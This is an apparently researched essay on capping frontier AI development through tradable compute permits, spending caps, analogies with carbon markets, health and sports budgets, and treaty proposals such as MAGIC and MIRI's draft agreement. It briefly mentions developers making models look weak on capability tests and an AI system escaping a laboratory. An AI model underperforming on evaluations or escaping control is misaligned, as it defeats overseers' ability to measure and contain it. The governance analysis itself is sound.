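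The freed chips could also go into safety. Gan considers a scenario in which development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving some compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, reduces that to 51% without delaying any new capability. The percentages rest on assumed risks and are not forecasts. But they show that a cap on inference could make AI either safer or more dangerous, depending on how the company uses the freed chips, which Bornstein and Bedi's scheme lets it decide.

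### Europe's surplus of carbon allowances

The EU Emissions Trading System requires power plants, factories and other covered businesses to hold an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Christoph recounts that regulators issued too many allowances at first, prices crashed and critics said the scheme had failed. If companies hold 100 allowances and want to emit only 95 tonnes, nobody needs to buy more, so the price falls towards zero and the cap doesn't reduce emissions. If companies can save the 5 spare allowances, they can also use them later to emit more than a tighter cap would otherwise allow.

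The EU has dealt with its surplus through a "market stability reserve", which absorbs allowances when too many are in circulation and releases them when they are scarce. Since 2023, allowances in the reserve above 400 million have become invalid, and by spring 2026 this had removed 3.2 billion, according to Industriemagazin's *EU-Emissionshandel* (2026). The surplus was still 1.02 billion in 2025, as The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* (2026) reports, so the reserve will absorb another 190 million over the year from September 2026.

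Allowances are no longer cheap, at €72.85 each on 10 April 2026, according to S&P Global's *European carbon prices hover near Eur73/mt as policy jitters ease* (2026). The European Commission says emissions under the scheme fell by 1.3% in 2025 and have halved since 2005, which keeps the EU on course for its target of a 62% cut by 2030.

The cap didn't cause all of that fall. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, reports that emissions from German industry under the scheme fell by 5.5% in 2025 and attributes this largely to a weak economy. The halving shows that a large economy can operate under a shrinking cap for two decades, but not how much higher emissions would have been without the cap. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty isolating a cap's effect if developers used less compute because investors had lost interest.

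Once the carbon price became a burden, governments wanted to soften the scheme. In March 2026 EU leaders told the Commission to review it to steady the price, and Industriemagazin reports that Austria's chancellor and nine other heads of government pressed for an earlier and broader review. On 20 October the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to raise the reserve's limit from 400 million to 700 million allowances, so fewer will be cancelled (Kefeli 2026, *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*). The Commission had wanted to end the cancellations altogether.

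Of the five tests, the carbon market does well on measurement. The European Environment Agency publishes emissions and allowances by country, sector and year, so outsiders can compare the two. Compute could be measured nearly as well, but risk weights could not. The carbon market also has an effective authority outside the group that can issue, withhold and cancel allowances, though politicians keep trying to influence it.

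New steel plants in the EU need allowances just as old ones do, so new entrants can't escape the cap. But the cap doesn't cover steel made elsewhere. The EU auctions up to 57% of its allowances and gives most of the rest away to keep industries from leaving. It is now replacing some of the free allowances with a charge on imports. SteelOrbis' *European Commission* reports that the Commission wants to extend that charge to 180 finished products such as washing machines, since importers could otherwise avoid it by shipping the machine instead of the steel. Border controls would be harder to apply to AI. A government could demand permits for any model that a company sells in its territory, wherever the training took place, but there would be no importer to charge for a model that anyone can download.

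Permit trading suits AI less well than carbon emissions, mainly because AI developers compete with each other and a regulator's mistakes would be harder to correct. A power station that sells allowances to a cement works doesn't lose customers to it, but an AI developer that sells permits to a rival might. When the EU found that it had issued too many allowances, it could cancel billions of them and tighten later limits. If an AI regulator issued too many permits, developers might already have used them to train a dangerous model, and cancelling the next year's permits would not remove that model.

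### When the only buyers are rivals

Rivalry can stop developers from trading permits at all. In the earlier race for $100 billion, four identical developers share a cap of $40 billion. Suppose each permit allows $1 billion of spending, and one developer sells 5 of its 10 permits to another. The buyer's chance of winning rises from 25% to 37.5%, which is worth $12.5 billion, or $7.5 billion after the extra spending. The seller's chance falls to 12.5%, so it loses $12.5 billion and saves $5 billion, a net loss of $7.5 billion. Because the buyer's gain only equals the seller's loss, no price would make both of them better off.

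Two developers can agree on a sale only if the buyer gets more out of the compute than the seller does. Permits will therefore tend to go to the developer that is already ahead, leaving both the seller and the developers that took no part in the sale further behind.

Developers might also buy permits to keep them from rivals. Suppose the regulator raises the cap from 40 to 50 and auctions the 10 new permits. A newcomer that won them all would have a 20% chance at the prize. It would expect to make $20 billion − $10 billion = $10 billion, so it would bid up to that amount. Each of the four existing developers would see its own chance fall from 25% to 20%, a loss of $5 billion, so none would pay $10 billion alone to leave the permits unused. But together they would lose $20 billion, so a joint bid, or a bid from a company formed by merging all four, could easily beat the newcomer's. Hoarding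 is therefore a danger mostly when the market is very concentrated or the developers collude, and the frontier has few enough companies for both to be realistic.

Even without hoarding, the permit price would be less informative than a carbon price. A frontier developer starts a large training run once or twice a year, so permits would be traded rarely and in large blocks. Bornstein and Bedi's model assumes that a company can buy or sell at a fixed price. But a developer that wanted a quarter of all permits would raise the price by bidding, and one that held a quarter could raise it by refusing to sell.

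Regulators could limit how many permits one developer holds, set some aside for newcomers or make unused ones expire. A holding limit of 30 out of 100 would stop a single developer from cornering the market. It would also add an individual limit to the group cap, and with only four developers it would leave little room for trade.

The same reader who replied to Sammet and Wale doubted that a price is worth the trouble when perhaps fewer than five companies have a realistic chance of winning the race. The reader argued that taxes suit billions of scattered polluters, while a handful of developers could simply ask an international body for permission to train. This is also a serious objection to permits. A carbon market leads polluters to cheap ways of cutting emissions that no official could find by visiting every factory, but an official could visit every frontier developer in a week. Permits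 would still keep the total fixed when a new developer arrives, but a regulator could do that without trade by dividing the shares again.

### Saved permits, split runs and better algorithms

Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save unused permits for later years, as carbon markets do. This is fairly harmless for carbon, because a tonne emitted in 2028 does about the same damage as a tonne emitted in 2026. But an AI developer with 25 permits a year could save them for three years and use 100 in the fourth, perhaps on one enormous run. The group would stay within its total over the four years and still produce the sudden jump that the cap was supposed to prevent. Permits that expired after a year would stop this, though developers would then start runs in December to use them up. Letting developers carry over a tenth might be a reasonable compromise.

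Developers could also split their training into runs too small to need permits, much as they could under SB 53's threshold. Christoph lists this among the difficulties of his own scheme. Sammet and Wale designed their tax so that ten small rounds of training would cost as much as one large round, and anyone who built on an existing model had to account for the data already in it. A permit scheme could similarly add up all the training that a developer and its affiliates do in a year, and exempt only one small annual amount. Another reader objected that a developer could train the parts of a model separately and join them afterwards. The proposal's defenders doubted this would work for the most capable systems, since a model probably has to be large while it is learning.

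A state could also try to train AI on ordinary computers that nobody counts. Plan A treats this as a risk if consumer chip production heads towards twice its present level. The plan would then extend cap-and-trade to those chips or have manufacturers redesign them so they can't train AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

Better algorithms are harder to deal with, because developers who use them break no rule. These algorithms let developers do more with each permit, so the regulator must keep cutting the total to keep the cap equally strict, and the cap itself would encourage developers to look for them. Bornstein and Bedi point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that found much cheaper ways to train and run its models while American export controls limited its access to the best chips. They count this in favour of their scheme, and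 such gains do help save electricity. But in a scheme meant to slow AI down, they would weaken the cap, and more so as it got tighter. The EU took 18 years to start cancelling surplus carbon allowances, whereas an AI regulator would probably have to revise its total every year.

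## Could the cap be set in money?

A compute cap does not cover the researchers who find better algorithms, and the regulator has to keep revising the cap as they find them. A spending cap would cover salaries as well as chips, and companies already keep their accounts in dollars. Health insurers and sports leagues have run group budgets for decades.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to cap the combined spending of frontier developers. The closest published idea is probably the spending threshold in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, where Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest regulating any company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development (R&D) in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company above that threshold would take on duties but could still spend as much as it liked.

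They prefer to set the threshold in money rather than training compute because companies change more slowly than models do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. A test based on OpenAI's spending would have covered the company regardless of which models it built.

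That is a good argument for a spending cap too, but a spending cap, like a compute cap, needs more precise figures than a trigger does. A company that spends $5 billion is above a $1 billion trigger threshold however it values its chips.

### Which dollars count?

The sample law by Ball and Ramakrishnan covers any activity intended to develop or train broadly capable models. An accountant would have to turn that definition into a list of costs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that firms already track R&D spending for budgets and taxes and can easily separate compute from labour. Separating research from customer service is harder, because firms use the same chips for both.

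The best recent figures come from Anthropic's prospectus. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion and serving free users cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split. If it relabelled a tenth of that $5.93 billion as the cost of serving customers, the total counted under a cap on research compute would fall by almost $600 million, even if it used its chips exactly as before.

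Final training runs account for much less than this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. About $500 million of that went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and other research. A cap on final runs alone would not have covered about nine-tenths of this spending.

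The investment figures in the news are far larger. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that early in 2026, Google planned $175–185 billion of capital spending for the year, Meta $115–135 billion and Amazon about $200 billion. Fortune reported that Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Google's parent company raised its plan to $195–205 billion. Much of this money pays for data centres where these companies run other companies' software or rent chips to other developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute.

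| What an auditor might count | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital spending that Google, Meta and Amazon planned in early 2026, for the year | $490–520 billion |
| Anthropic's whole compute bill, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion |
| Anthropic's training, research and internal use, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion |
| Anthropic's own capital spending, first half of 2026 | $0.48 billion |
| OpenAI's R&D compute, 2024 | About $5 billion |
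| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | About $0.5 billion |

The figure for Anthropic's own capital spending comes from *Anthropic's S-1*, an article in the finance newsletter OnlyCFO. This spending is so small because Anthropic rents most of its computing power. A cap on capital spending would restrict Google, which builds data centres, but would barely restrict Anthropic.

If the regulator counted both construction and rent, it would count some of the money twice. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Suppose Google builds a data centre for $10 billion and charges Anthropic $3 billion to use it for a year. The same chips would then add $13 billion to the group's total. It would make more sense to count only the $3 billion and attribute it to Anthropic, because Anthropic decides how the chips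 are used.

### The same chips at two prices

Google also uses its own chips, and the regulator would need a price for them. Suppose a chip costs Google $1 an hour to own and run, and Google rents it out at $2. With a $10 billion share, a developer that rents gets 5 billion chip-hours, while Google gets 10 billion if it charges its own researchers only what the chips cost.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates the cost of training runs in two ways. One method spreads the purchase price of the hardware over its useful life and assigns the run its share. The other uses cloud rental prices and gives higher estimates. A regulator could value every developer's chip-hours at the same price, but then the chip part of the money cap would be a compute cap expressed in dollars.

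It also matters when the regulator counts an expense. A one-gigawatt AI data centre needs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the regulator counts cash when the owner pays it, the $38 billion counts against the cap in the first year, and only the running cost counts afterwards. If the owner spreads the upfront cost over five years, the data centre counts for $8.5 billion a year, including running costs. Under the cash method, a developer that filled its data centres just before the cap began could train on them for years while using very little of its cap.

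Developers have already signed contracts for much of their future compute. Tom's Hardware adds up about $800 billion of named deals in Anthropic's prospectus, some running until 2036, and Anthropic can't easily leave most of them. It could still comply with a cap on research spending by using the chips to serve customers, but a cap on its whole compute bill might force it to pay for chips it wasn't allowed to use.

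A cap set in money could undercount pay that comes as shares. Accountants usually value shares on the day the company grants them. If a researcher's shares then triple in value, the researcher earns far more than the accounts show, so a young company could hire expensive people without using much of its cap. Developers could also obtain data without spending money, for example by giving a publisher free access to a model in exchange.

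A regulator couldn't avoid these choices by taking the total loss or total cost from a company's published accounts. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, not from spending on chips or researchers. Hindustan Times explains that the charge arose mainly because Anthropic had become more valuable.

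### What $40 billion buys three years later

Even with perfect accounts, a fixed spending cap would become less strict as algorithms improved. "Effective compute" is the amount of computing a developer would have needed to get the same result with older algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, constant spending buys 27 times the effective compute after three years. To hold effective compute at its starting level, the regulator would have to cut a $40 billion cap to about $1.5 billion over that time.

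Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which studied language models released between 2012 and 2023, estimated that it halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The nine-month estimate in the George Washington University article falls within that range.

| Compute needed halves every | Efficiency gain in one year | Effective compute per dollar after three years |
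|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 147 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| 9 months | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 6 times |

If a regulator planned for eight months and the true figure was five, its cap would be more than six times too loose by the third year. The estimate may already be too slow, because it comes from models built before AI systems did much of the research.

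Cheaper hardware would loosen the cap further. If each dollar also bought 30% more raw computing every year, the factor of 27 would become about 59. But hardware can also get more expensive. Memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in Epoch AI's latest breakdown, up from 52% at the start of 2024, so a memory shortage could tighten a money cap without any decision by the regulator.

Still, a cap that loosens in absolute terms can slow developers down more each year, because their spending would otherwise have kept growing. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found that the cost of frontier training runs had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. On that trend, spending would be almost 14 times higher after three years. If the cap held spending flat, developers would have 27 times their original effective compute by then, compared with about 370 times without the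 cap. Whether that is strict enough depends on whether the danger comes from reaching a certain capability at all or from reaching it quickly.

The recent trend is even steeper at Anthropic, whose compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

This comparison assumes that algorithms improve just as fast under the cap. They might improve more slowly, since developers would have less compute for experiments, but the cap would probably have to be very low to slow them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined the compute used for past improvements and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. It projects that by 2028 the median new improvement will need about 10^24 operations and a cluster equivalent to around 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Caps at those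 levels might slow progress, but they are only a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. A cap that still allowed one frontier training run would therefore leave room for many experiments.

The regulator could measure the rate of progress and adjust the cap, rather than guess the rate in advance. The AI Futures Project recommends something similar for its compute minimums, using a general index of AI capabilities and private tests that companies can't prepare for. A money cap could shrink whenever models improved faster than planned. Developers would then have a reason to make their models look weak on the tests, and one member's breakthrough could shrink the cap for the whole group.

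### Medicare's formula for doctors

The United States tried an adjustable group budget for doctors. Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays doctors a fee for each service. In 1997 Congress introduced the Sustainable Growth Rate, a formula meant to keep total spending on doctors' services close to a target.

The target grew each year with four things: doctors' costs, the number of patients in traditional Medicare, economic output per person, and changes in the law. If costs rose by 2%, patient numbers by 1% and real output per person by 1.5%, and the law stayed the same, the target rose by

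1.02 × 1.01 × 1.015 − 1 = 4.6%

Medicare then compared its spending with the target and adjusted the following year's fees. The adjustment was

0.75 × (last year's target − last year's spending) / last year's spending
+ 0.33 × (total target since 1996 − total spending since 1996) / (last year's spending × growth of the target)

where 4.6% growth enters as 1.046. Suppose Medicare spent 100 last year against a target of 96, and had overspent by 12 in total since 1996. The first part is −3% and the second about −3.8%, so the adjustment is −6.8%. (The law didn't let it fall below −7% or rise above 3%.) With doctors' costs up 2%, fees would change by 1.02 × 0.932 − 1, a cut of about 5%.

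All doctors faced the same cut. A doctor who ordered an extra scan received the whole fee, while hundreds of thousands of colleagues shared the consequences, so the formula gave no individual doctor a reason to hold back. Free-riding would be weaker among four AI developers, because each would bear about a quarter of any shared cut.

A cut of about 5% did take effect in 2002. Doctors warned that they would stop seeing Medicare patients, and Congress blocked the next one. From 2003 to 2014 it passed 17 laws to prevent or delay cuts. These laws mostly postponed the cuts without forgiving the overspending, so the cut Congress had to override kept growing. By the spring of 2015 doctors faced a cut of about 21%. In April Congress repealed the formula and replaced it with small fixed increases.

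The formula may still have restrained spending a little, since the emergency laws usually raised fees by less than doctors' costs rose. But a cap whose penalty the legislature cancels every year is only a spending target. Legislators could easily cancel an AI cap's penalty too, if a long overrun produced a correction large enough to shut down several companies' research at once. Small automatic corrections would probably last longer than one that builds up for a decade.

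### More treatment for the same money in Germany

Germany corrected its cap without an annual vote. From 1993, a federal law said that public health insurers' payments to office-based doctors could grow no faster than the incomes of the insurers' members. The insurers gave each regional doctors' association a budget, which the association divided among its doctors.

Each service was worth a number of points. The association set the value of a point by dividing the budget by the total number of points its doctors had claimed. Suppose the budget is €100 million and doctors claim 1 billion points. A point is worth 10 cents, and a 200-point examination earns €20. If every doctor does 20% more work, a point falls to 8.3 cents and the examination earns €16.67. The doctors have worked harder for the same €100 million, and a doctor who had carried on as before would have lost a sixth of her income.

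Economists call this a treadmill. After a new fee schedule came into force in Germany in 1996, doctors claimed so many more points that the value of a point dropped sharply. In 1997 the doctors' associations had to add individual limits under the group cap, restricting how many points each practice could claim.

German insurers stayed within their budgets much more reliably than Medicare did, because the price fell automatically when the volume rose. But some work went unpaid, and practices had little reason to accept more patients once they reached their limit. Germany removed the budgets for children's doctors in 2023 and for family doctors in October 2025.

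An AI regulator could copy the arithmetic by scaling down developers' requests. If four developers each ask to spend $10 billion under a $40 billion cap, they all get what they asked for. If one of them asks for $20 billion instead, requests total $50 billion and each developer gets 80% of its request. The one that asked for more may now spend $16 billion, and the other three $8 billion each. Next year all four will ask for $20 billion and get $10 billion each. Total spending stays within the cap, but the regulator can no longer learn from the requests what developers need.

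### Money held back from basketball players

In the US, the National Basketball Association's agreement with the players' union entitles players to about half of the league's basketball revenue. Teams sign players individually, so nobody can know in advance what share of revenue the contracts will add up to. The league therefore withholds 10% of each player's pay in an escrow account until auditors have checked the season's revenue and it knows whether total pay exceeded the players' share.

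Suppose revenue is $10 billion, the players' share is half and their contracts total $5.3 billion. The escrow holds $530 million. The owners take $300 million, which reduces the players' total pay to $5 billion, and the players get the other $230 million back. Each player loses about 5.7% of his contract, however much his own team spent.

An escrow works as long as the overrun is smaller than the deposit. If the contracts totalled $6 billion, the account would hold only $600 million, which wouldn't cover an overrun of $1 billion. Something like this happened in the National Hockey League, which has a similar system. After the pandemic emptied the arenas in 2020, players owed the owners more than $1 billion and repaid it out of later seasons' pay.

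For AI, a deposit has an obvious attraction, because the regulator wouldn't have to chase a developer for money it had already spent. A limit that follows revenue is less attractive. Suppose a law had held Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use to half of its revenue. Tom's Hardware's figures show how it would have worked:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
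| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Allowed under the invented rule | $0.58 billion | $8.15 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The rule would have forced Anthropic to halve this spending in 2025. A year later, with nearly five times as much research compute and much stronger models, the company would have been more than $2 billion under the cap. Limiting spending to a share of revenue keeps a sports league solvent, but for AI developers the limit would loosen as sales grew.

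### Formula 1's limit on each team

Formula 1's cost cap looks most like a limit on technical development, although it applies to each team separately. The FIA, the sport's governing body, introduced it in 2021. Leigh (2023), in *Examining Formula One's cost cap*, notes that the cap is a fixed figure for each calendar year, unlike the financial rules in European football.

The FIA meant the cap to make races closer and keep teams financially stable, not to slow cars down. It also uses a sliding scale that allows successful teams less aerodynamic testing. According to the Associated Press article *FIA considers eliminating cost cap*, the rules have made the competition closer.

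The original cap excluded many costs, including marketing, travel, and the pay of drivers and the three highest-paid members of staff. Engines have a separate cap. Exclusions like these shift competitive spending to whatever remains uncapped. If an AI cap left out the pay of each company's best researchers, developers would compete for them even more fiercely than they do now.

Several teams belong to car makers, which could supply them with cheap parts or hide costs in another company. The FIA therefore specifies which companies a team must report on, and a team that buys something from a sister company for less than its market value has to adjust the price up to that value. A regulator pricing Google's chips would need a similar rule.

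Red Bull exceeded the cap by £1.86 million, or 1.6%, in the cap's first year. The team had wrongly left out costs such as catering and some staff expenses, and the FIA accepted that the overrun would have been about 0.4% if Red Bull had handled a tax credit correctly. In October 2022, ten months after the season ended, the team agreed to a $7 million fine and a 10% cut in aerodynamic testing. Its driver Max Verstappen kept the 2021 championship, which he had won by eight points. In 2023 Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races.

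The breach was small and may not have changed any results. But a ten-month audit would be a serious problem in AI, because it could finish after the overspending developer had released its next model. Formula 1 also treats an overrun below 5% as minor. For a developer with a $10 billion share, 5% is $500 million, about what OpenAI spent on all its final training runs in 2024.

In May 2025 the FIA's president, Mohammed Ben Sulayem, said that the cap was "just giving the FIA a headache" and that he was considering scrapping it. The FIA's *Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)* (2026), dated 25 June, still contain a cap, with separate articles on exclusions and adjustments. Barretto's *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?* puts the cap at $215 million for 2026, an increase of $80 million. Part of the increase reflects inflation and costs that used to be outside the cap, so teams can't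 spend all of the extra money on faster cars.

### Who could withhold the money?

The five tests show why budgets have worked better for doctors and basketball players than they would for AI developers.

| Test | Medicare | German doctors | Basketball escrow | Formula 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable? | Yes, from bills | Yes, from points claimed | Yes, from contracts and audited revenue | Mostly, with disputes over exclusions |
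| Closed membership? | Yes, for payment by Medicare | Yes, for payment by public insurers | Yes | Yes |
| Effective outside sanction? | On paper, until Congress blocked it | Yes, the price fell automatically | Yes, the league already held the money | Yes, but slow |
| Direct rivals? | Only weakly | Only weakly | Yes, for jobs and pay | Yes |
| Repairable? | Yes, through later fees | Yes, through the point value | Yes, through later pay | Money yes, lost races no |

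In the first three schemes, whoever enforced the budget also controlled the members' pay. Medicare could pay a doctor less for next year's operations, and a basketball team could withhold part of a player's salary. In Formula 1, the FIA doesn't control the teams' pay, but a team it excludes has nowhere else to race.

No single payer funds AI developers. Anthropic had nearly 12,000 customers spending at least $100,000 a year, Hindustan Times reported, and its share offering could raise as much as $100 billion from investors in several countries. A government trying to cut off Anthropic's funding would have to restrict all of these customers and investors.

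A law could reach Anthropic's suppliers more easily, because only a few companies provide most of the compute. It could require them to stop supplying compute for a developer's research once the developer had used its share. But Google, one of the largest suppliers, has its own models to sell, and so does SpaceXAI, which will charge Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised chips are running. These suppliers would lose rent by cutting off a customer, but they would also hold back a rival. So the regulator, not the suppliers, would have to decide when a developer had reached its limit.

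A government could instead copy the basketball league and collect a deposit from each developer before the year begins. In the race for $100 billion, a developer with a $10 billion share gained $5.5 billion by breaking the cap. At the league's rate of 10%, its deposit would put only $1 billion at risk. To deter cheating, the deposit would have to exceed $5.5 billion, more than half of the developer's permitted spending, even if the auditors caught every breach.

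## How would a ceiling on a country or bloc reach the developers inside it?

A deposit restrains a developer only if a government can force the developer to pay it, and American regulators cannot force a developer in Shanghai to pay. People who want to limit AI worldwide therefore turn to treaties. But treaties bind states, and nearly all frontier AI comes from companies. For a worldwide ceiling to work, governments must agree on a limit, and each must then enforce it on its own developers.

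### Two countries and 50 units

Suppose two countries agree to use at most 50 units of compute a year for frontier training, 30 in the first country and 20 in the second. The first country has three developers. Its government can give each of them 10 units, auction permits, or divide the 30 units some other way, and the second country has no reason to care which. If a fourth developer starts up in the first country, all four must share the same 30 units, so the second country is no worse off.

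A country can exceed its ceiling even when every developer in it obeys the law. If lobbying persuades the first government to license 12 units for each of its three developers, they will use 36. The country will then be 6 units over its ceiling, but it cannot punish any of the developers because none has broken domestic law. If it licenses 10 units each and one developer uses 13, the country has still broken the treaty, even though its own law forbade the excess. A careful government would license perhaps 27 units in total and keep 3 in reserve.

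The international level has a different weakness, because the governments that enforce the limit have their own reasons to exceed it. They want AI for their armies and intelligence services. If the first country secretly trains with 5 extra units at a military site, the real total is 55, but the two countries report a total of 50. A government can also leave the treaty.

The treaty must also specify which country's ceiling a developer's compute counts towards. A developer from the first country might rent 5 units from a data centre in the second. If the treaty counts compute where the chips are, those units use a quarter of the second country's ceiling. If it counts compute by the developer's nationality, the first country's inspectors need records from a data centre abroad. Location is easier to check, but counting by location encourages developers to use data centres in whichever country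 has room under its ceiling.

Governments can avoid negotiating national shares by agreeing on one rule for every developer in the world, such as a maximum size for a training run. Like any individual limit, such a rule does not cap the world's total. Most published treaty proposals still use a common rule.

### A worldwide limit on each training run

In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) asks governments to forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. Companies between that limit and a lower "danger threshold" would have to convince a regulator that their systems were safe. One leading country would adopt the limit first and then offer a treaty to the others. Countries that joined would get technical help, while the rest would face export controls on advanced chips and possibly sanctions. Miotti hoped that most major AI powers would sign within a year of Britain's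 AI safety summit in November 2023, but they did not.

A draft treaty that Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil puts the danger threshold at 10^21 FLOP and covers armies as well as companies, but it is much vaguer about enforcement. Governments would report their own large concentrations of AI hardware, and would later negotiate about outside inspections and an agency to run them. One reader pointed out that the draft never defines a large concentration. States would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The draft sets no penalty, and a country could leave with six months' notice. The treaty would take effect after only two ratifications, so two countries with no frontier developers could bring it into force.

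Miotti would allow only one institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), to train systems above the limit. MAGIC would bring scientists from the member states together in a closed, highly secure facility. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes this arrangement in more detail but leaves aside whether it is politically feasible. The draft treaty doesn't mention MAGIC.

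One critic called MAGIC's exemption from the limit a very bad idea. The critic argued that a limit is needed because nobody knows how to build such systems safely, and that a system that escapes from an international laboratory is as dangerous as one that escapes from OpenAI. If the limit is so low that crossing it is harmless, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects. If crossing it might be dangerous, MAGIC shouldn't cross it either. The critic also thought the public would accept a ban on everyone more readily than a ban with an exemption.

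The best defence of MAGIC comes from Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a team without rivals has no reason to skimp on safety. But the model assumes that a team can make its AI safe by working more slowly. If nobody knows how to make the AI safe at any pace, removing the team's rivals won't make it safe, and the critic is right. An exemption for studying how to control systems near the limit seems defensible, but one for going far beyond it is much harder to justify.

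### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) specify much of what the earlier treaty left open. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Their agreement would also forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers could use at most 10^23 FLOP to train existing models further, because many of those models already exceed the 10^24 limit and anyone can download some of them.

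Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. A French developer would therefore need permission from Washington and Beijing as well as Paris. Each government would also have to stop anyone in its territory from breaking the limits, and create or empower an agency to punish forbidden research. The draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. After the United States ratified it, Congress passed a law in 1998 that bound American companies.

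Inspectors can't watch every computer, so the draft makes governments gather the important chips first. Within 120 days, any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared by the government. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain private property. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so restricting a data centre to slow cables could also prevent training there. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

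The cut-off of 16 chips follows from the training limits. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, then after two years the same 16 chips could match an original 10^24 run in about 81 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips, though they admit that such bans are normally a bad idea. They would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and placing auditors in high-risk organisations, but a few people working on a new method with ordinary computers would be very hard to catch.

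Large secret projects are easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. If a country suspected an undeclared site, it could ask for an inspection within 24 hours. But a council initially made up of the United States and China would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which both countries would certainly use anyway. A proven violation could lead to diplomatic pressure, sanctions and, in the worst case, direct action to disrupt the project.

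One clause in the draft comes close to a group cap. The council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, to stop a country from stockpiling them and then leaving the agreement. If factories could make 5 million chips a year and each chip lasted four years, the world's stock would level off at 20 million no matter how many developers there were. The draft doesn't say how countries would divide the chips.

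### Gigawatts and growth rates

In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger suggests that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres can be built. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and satellites can see data centres. The limit would apply to total new capacity rather than to each training run. Each government could enforce its part through building permits and grid connections, and would have to decide which developers got the power.

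Wenger proposes checking the limit much as inspectors check civilian nuclear sites. Governments would declare their large data centres, an agency would keep records of the chips, and inspectors could visit at short notice. He argues that the companies would benefit too, because their customers are years away from making full use of existing models. Any limit that saves the companies money appeals to them in this way, as the race for $100 billion showed.

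The limit is coarse, as Wenger says, because it would restrict new data centres but not what companies do in existing ones. A developer could therefore move its existing chips from serving customers to research. Chips are also becoming more energy-efficient. If their efficiency doubles every 2.6 years, roughly the pace since 2000, a gigawatt could power nearly four times as much computing after five years. Wenger would also let other countries build more data centres to serve their own people, and American and Chinese developers could rent that capacity unless the agreement forbade it.

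Another proposal, made in 2023, would let training runs grow, but only slowly. It asks the whole world to limit the growth of training compute to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the yearly growth is

10^0.2 ≈ 1.58

or about 1.6 times. Over five years it comes to 10^(5 × 0.2) = 10 times. The compute used for frontier training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would be 5^5 = 3,125 times higher after five years.

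The proposal's limit starts at 10^24 FLOP in 2022 and would rise to about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026. A developer couldn't train a model at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP until 2032. Today's frontier developers are far above the 2026 limit. A reader of the proposal objected that anyone who hadn't already built a model like GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029. The reader thought governments and companies would be much more likely to adopt a limit that started from existing models.

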